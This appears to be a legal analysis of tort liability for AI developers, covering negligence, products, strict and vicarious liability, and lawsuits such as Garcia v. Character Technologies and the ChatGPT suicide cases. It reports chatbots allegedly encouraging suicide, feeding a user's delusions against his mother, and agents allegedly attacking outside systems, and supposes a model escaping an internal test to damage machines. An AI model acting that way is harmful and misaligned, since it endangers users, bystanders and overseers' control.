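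Choi's concern about disagreement among experts is reasonable, but the ordinary standard can accommodate it. If two methods of training a model are about equally safe, a developer who chooses either one has taken reasonable care in that choice.

### Proving that the developer was careless

A claimant usually has to identify what the developer did wrong. That can be difficult when a model's behavior depends on its training data, later adjustments, testing, safeguards and how the developer released it. Even the developer may not know which of these led to a particular answer.

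Ramakrishnan thinks lawyers exaggerate this problem. Courts decide whether people were careless without examining their brains, and they judge car makers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates. A claimant suing an AI developer can likewise look for a skipped test or an ignored warning in the company's records, and does not need to trace the harmful answer through the model's weights.

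The plaintiff will probably need an expert to explain the developer's records, and independent experts are scarce. Many of those who test advanced models used to work for the companies that make them, and some may still own shares. Outside testing organizations also depend on the companies for access to the models. Developers also have reason to be wary of keeping thorough records, because a plaintiff can later use a test that revealed a danger to prove that they knew about it.

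The law already has a doctrine for accidents whose exact cause is hidden, called *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, and he did not have to show which worker had let it go. Under section 17, a jury may infer that the defendant was negligent when the accident is of a type that ordinarily results from negligence by a class of actors, and the defendant is the relevant member of that class.

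Ramakrishnan would adapt this doctrine to AI by letting a jury find for the claimant, without further evidence of carelessness, when a model plainly malfunctions. Many states have a similar rule for defective products. He suggests defining a malfunction either as behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or as behavior that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself would meet either definition.

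One objection is that claimants would stop investigating if they no longer had to prove carelessness. Their investigations uncover internal documents that can embarrass a company and alert regulators. Ramakrishnan accepts that this would be a real loss but thinks it unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He adds that claimants would still have good reason to look for evidence of serious wrongdoing, since it can lead to punitive damages.

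A more serious objection is that a malfunction may be weak evidence of how careful the developer was. Ramakrishnan argues that egregious behavior strongly suggests that the developer either missed a risk it could have detected or released the model knowing of the risk. But people have an enormous number of conversations with a popular model, and reasonable care does not require a developer to prevent every failure.

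Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful developers' models encourage a suicide once in 100 million conversations and careless developers' models do so ten times as often. If each group handles half of all conversations, about 91% of these incidents involve a careless developer. If careless developers handle only 5% of conversations, the figure falls to about 34%. The malfunction is the same in both situations, but in the second, such accidents do not ordinarily result from negligence.

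This objection does not defeat the modest version of the proposal. The developer has the test results and knows how often its model fails, so it can show the jury that the failure was rare and that it took sensible precautions. Ramakrishnan also considers a stronger rule, under which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. That rule is harder to justify until there is better evidence of how often careful developers' models fail. Under either version, judges should exclude cases in which a user worked hard to get around the safeguards, because the model's behavior is then weaker evidence of the developer's care.

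### Linking the carelessness to the harm

To prove factual causation, the claimant must show that the developer's lack of care caused her injury, not only that the model did. If the developer skipped a safety test, she must show that the test would probably have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back.

Courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness itself is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. The court reasoned that the overdose was wrongful because it raised the risk of harmful side effects. Since such harm had followed, it held that a jury could infer causation. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency toward people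 injured by AI.

That leniency may not help the victim of a cyberattack who cannot show which model the attacker used. A company that hosts its own model can log users' requests. If it publishes the weights, there may be no record of what users ask the model to do, which gives developers a perverse reason to prefer this riskier form of release.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The practical effect may be modest. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerously misaligned behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers sued over such behavior have all argued that they took reasonable precautions.

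The section also lets developers present other evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If a model escaped from a test and damaged another company's machines, its developer could not defend against a California lawsuit by arguing that the model had acted on its own. The developer could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the escape, or that the other company was partly at fault because its security was poor.

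## How the first lawsuits have gone, and the case for other liability rules

Most of the early injury suits against AI developers concern chatbots whose users killed themselves or, in a few cases, other people. In its *Order* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let a negligence claim in one of these suits proceed. Judge Anne Conway found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged a duty of care, but she relied on Florida precedent and did not cite section 7.

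### A duty of care in Florida

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app whose users chat with fictional characters. Megan Garcia alleged that her son, Sewell Setzer III, started using it at fourteen and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He quit his basketball team and saw a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked a character what she would say if he came home to her right then. The reply encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

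The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim, so the order contains no findings about what happened to Sewell or why.

The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and therefore owed him no duty. In Florida, a defendant who ordinarily has no duty to prevent a suicide can acquire one by taking custody and control of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son but argued that its control over the app was enough. Conway noted that she cited no authority for this.

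The claim survived on another ground. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever a human activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others." A later Florida decision adds that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Conway found that Garcia had alleged both foreseeable risk and control. Garcia's complaint repeatedly described what the defendants knew about the dangers, and they had released the app to the public anyway.

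Like section 7, the *McCain* test bases the duty on the creation of a risk, but it still considers foreseeability, in a general form, when deciding whether a duty exists. The requirement of control has no counterpart in section 7(a). It could matter a great deal for models whose weights anyone can download, unless courts look at the control the developer had on the day of release.

Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She thought that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, and that in any case the company had directed it at Sewell, not his mother.

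### Free speech, Section 230 and products

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which are constitutionally protected, but had not explained how the two were alike. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to a language model.

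This defense remains open, and it is stronger than the order suggests. If the right belongs to the listener, the lack of a human author does not obviously defeat it. But winning that point would not necessarily end a case like Garcia's, because courts allow liability for some kinds of speech, such as fraud, and she also complained about design choices, including the lack of age checks.

Conway did not rule on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Chatbot developers will have trouble using this defense, because the statute counts anyone partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it, and the developer's own model generates the answers. The defense is more plausible when a user designed the character, but Garcia alleged that even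 these characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

Florida's strict products liability applies only to products, and courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. Conway therefore let Garcia's claims proceed where they arose from defects in the app, such as the missing age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not where they arose from ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction will be hard to maintain because some design decisions, such as making a character stutter to seem nervous, are carried out through the character's words.

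No jury heard the case, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and the ruling does not bind Florida's state courts. Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google, the other main corporate defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four related ones. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope of winning in the end. He may be right about final judgments, but a company that fails to get a case dismissed must usually hand over internal documents and prepare for trial, which is often reason enough to settle.

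### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, filed *First County Bank v. OpenAI*. Police said that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

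Both cases belong to a group of 13 that a San Francisco judge coordinated at the end of January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The group had grown to 33 by December 1 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Most of the claimants plead both negligence and strict products liability. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If that argument succeeded, it would defeat the products claims but not the negligence claims.

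Adams was not the person using ChatGPT, so her case is the better test of a general duty. Section 7 would protect her as it protects a driver who comes upon a trampoline in the road. California judges start from a similar default duty but can make exceptions on policy grounds. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the state's high court held that employers owe no duty to stop workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families. The harm was foreseeable, but the court feared the burden of so many potential claims. OpenAI could argue that the people around its users are just as numerous. The comparison is imperfect, because an employer has little control over a virus spreading everywhere, while OpenAI can change how its model responds to a delusional user.

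Soelberg's own estate has sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide. In April 2026 the judge refused to pause that case, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. The ruling did not settle whether OpenAI owed a duty.

Suits over two shootings raise the question of whether a developer must warn anyone. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families of victims in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, accuse OpenAI of giving the shooter a defective version of ChatGPT and of failing to alert the authorities after it flagged her account for planning gun violence. Under the Restatement, section 7 applies to the first claim because supplying a chatbot that encourages violence creates a risk. The second claim alleges a failure to protect, so the families need an affirmative duty. The closest is the duty of psychotherapists to protect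 people whom a patient threatens, which California's high court recognized in *Tarasoff* (1976). Extending it to a company with hundreds of millions of users would be a large step.

OpenAI is also asking a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under *McCain*, duty depends on the general type of risk, so OpenAI's lack of knowledge about this gunman should matter more to breach than to duty.

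Other claimants rely mainly on different laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, chiefly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about safety. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). In November four advocacy groups sued five developers over agents that had allegedly attacked outside computer systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders and does not plead negligence, which is sensible for groups that have presumably suffered no physical harm themselves.

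### Products liability

Under products liability, a company that sells a defective product can be liable to someone who cannot show how it was careless. Justice Traynor gave the classic argument for this rule in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He argued that an injured person does not know how the factory works and can hardly identify what went wrong. This applies even more to someone hurt by a model that its own developers cannot fully explain. Many states also let injured bystanders sue, so the rule could help people like Adams.

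A product liability claim depends heavily on what counts as a defect. In the Institute's 1998 Restatement on products, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. A chatbot that encourages suicide may be working as its developer built it. If so, the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which is close to proving negligence. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, an article summarized on The ALI Adviser, criticizes the 1998 Restatement for discarding an older test based on consumers' expectations. Under that test, a family could simply argue that nobody expects a chatbot to encourage suicide.

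Ramakrishnan objects that products liability covers only what a company sells or distributes commercially, so it would not cover harm from a model that the company uses internally, from stolen weights, or from many openly released models. He also thinks it could lead jurors to focus on the finished product and its consumers, when the failure may lie in the company's procedures and the victims may be strangers. These are good reasons not to rely on products liability alone, but they don't justify denying it to the families of chatbot users. Ramakrishnan accepts that extending products liability to AI models may be justified on balance.

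*Untangling AI Liability*, by Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, proposes products liability or strict liability for some harms, negligence for others, and no liability for the rest. This has some appeal, because the law already treats a car's faulty brakes differently from its careless driver. However, the same model can be used to tutor a child or write malware, so courts would have to classify each use and choose a default rule for the uses they hadn't classified. Negligence could be that default, which makes the proposal more compatible with a general duty of care than it first appears.

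### Strict liability

Under section 20 of the Restatement, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the physical harm it causes, however careful they were. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

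Weil's argument about dangers with no known safeguard fits the first requirement well. Under strict liability, even a careful company would have to consider such harm when deciding whether to build the model, and jurors would not have to decide how an AI laboratory should work.

Section 20's second requirement, that the activity not be in common usage, is harder to meet. Only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, but the drafters thought electricity transmission was in common usage even where one company did it, because the wires reach most buildings. A popular chatbot seems similar. A court could more easily apply section 20 to testing whether an unreleased model can write a computer worm, because that activity doesn't seem to be in common usage.

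Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability would discourage developers from offering features that mostly benefit other people. Suppose a feature is worth $100 million, of which the developer captures $10 million, and causes $20 million of harm despite all reasonable care. Society is better off with the feature, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million by offering it. Under negligence law, the developer would keep the feature and the injured people would bear the $20 million. Supporters of strict liability can fairly ask why a few victims should bear the losses for everyone else's benefit, and can point out that a developer with paying subscribers could raise its prices to cover them.

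*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that the usual case for strict liability leaves out how much strict liability would raise the cost of compensating victims through insurance.

### Vicarious liability

Employers are liable for torts that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they hired and supervised those employees carefully. Some scholars would apply the same rule to AI agents. Otherwise, a company might reduce its liability by replacing its sales staff with software. The rule would also help people defrauded by an AI sales agent, because such victims ordinarily have no claim in negligence.

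Treating an AI agent as an employee would make its employer liable only if the agent committed a tort, and courts have no settled way to decide whether software has done so. A judge would need something to compare an agent with before calling it careless. A model may calculate better than any human accountant and still invent a tax rule that no accountant would believe. If the judge compared it with other models, such an error might count as normal. The court would also have to decide whether the agent's employer was the developer or the business using it. Ramakrishnan considers these difficulties serious and would rather expand the developer's own duty of care.

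### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

In Ramakrishnan's view, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. It also covers the widest range of accidents, including those where a company carelessly gives a dangerous but properly working model to the wrong customer. The table compares the four rules in two situations where the developer has sold nothing.

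| Rule | Must the claimant prove the developer was careless? | A model escapes from an internal test and damages machines | A thief uses stolen weights to damage machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | Covered | Covered if careless security allowed the theft |
| Products liability | Not always | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Strict liability under section 20 | No | Covered if the testing was abnormally dangerous | Uncertain |
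| Vicarious liability | No | Covered only if software can commit a tort | Unlikely, since the model was working for the thief |

Strict liability could cover as much as negligence if courts applied section 20 broadly, so the case for negligence also depends on whether the benefits that developers cannot charge for are as large as Ramakrishnan believes.

### Problems that negligence law does not solve

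No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. If the company goes bankrupt, people with injury claims generally rank behind its secured lenders. Garcia alleged that a $2.7 billion deal in 2024, in which Google licensed Character Technologies' model and rehired its founders, had left only a shell of a company. Her claims against Google were therefore very important, since Google could pay. Conway had let her argue that Google supplied a component of the app and knowingly assisted Character Technologies.

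A company that cannot pay in full also has too little reason to be careful. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $50 million in expected damage. Under strict liability, it would save the company only $5 million in expected liability, because the company can never lose more than $1 billion. Under negligence, it would save the company $10 million, because a careful company owes nothing. Negligence gives the company a stronger incentive here, but if the precaution cost $20 million, the company would lose money by taking it under either rule.

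Weil would respond by adding punitive damages to the awards for smaller accidents, which the company can afford to pay. In the example, $9 billion of the damage would go unpaid, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $90 million. If the same conduct also had a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident, a jury could add $900 million to the award for that accident, since a 10% chance of paying $900 million is also an expected loss of $90 million. But the punitive damages would then be 18 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The jury would also need to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened.

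Liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society depends so heavily on those companies to discover the risks. In *Garcia*, for example, Google's employees had researched the dangers its chatbots posed to users, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that allegations about their work could support an inference that Google actually knew the app was defective. The claim of knowing assistance required actual knowledge, not just a careless failure to find out, so the research made Google more vulnerable to that claim.

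Negligence law reduces this problem somewhat, because a developer that skips an obvious test can be liable for harm from dangers it should have known about. Negligence law helps least with new dangers, because a claimant would have to prove what a test would have found when nobody had yet designed that test.

Courts are also slow. Almost two years passed between Sewell's death and the settlement, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the ChatGPT litigation could last for years. If a case reaches a jury, people with no technical training will have to judge an old decision about a model while knowing that it ended badly. Ramakrishnan concludes that the country urgently needs regulators or independent experts who can make developers investigate and reduce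 these risks in advance.

### The Institute's project and Congress

The American Law Institute announced its project on civil liability for AI in 2024. Like section 7, the project focuses on bodily injury and property damage, and leaves copyright, defamation and privacy to other projects. Ramakrishnan's fellow reporter is Mark Geistfeld of New York University. They are writing Principles instead of a Restatement because, as Geistfeld explained at the launch, there were not yet enough cases to restate. Principles recommend what the law should be, so judges may give them less weight than a summary of existing decisions. A draft becomes the Institute's official position only when its Council and members approve it.

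Congress could act first. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal law based on products liability. That could spare claimants from having to argue that a chatbot is a product, but it may not help someone injured by a model that its developer never distributed. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers disclose certain information about the models. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them by then.

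In 2025, House Republicans proposed a broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Goldman thought its effect on suits like Garcia's would depend on the final wording, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.
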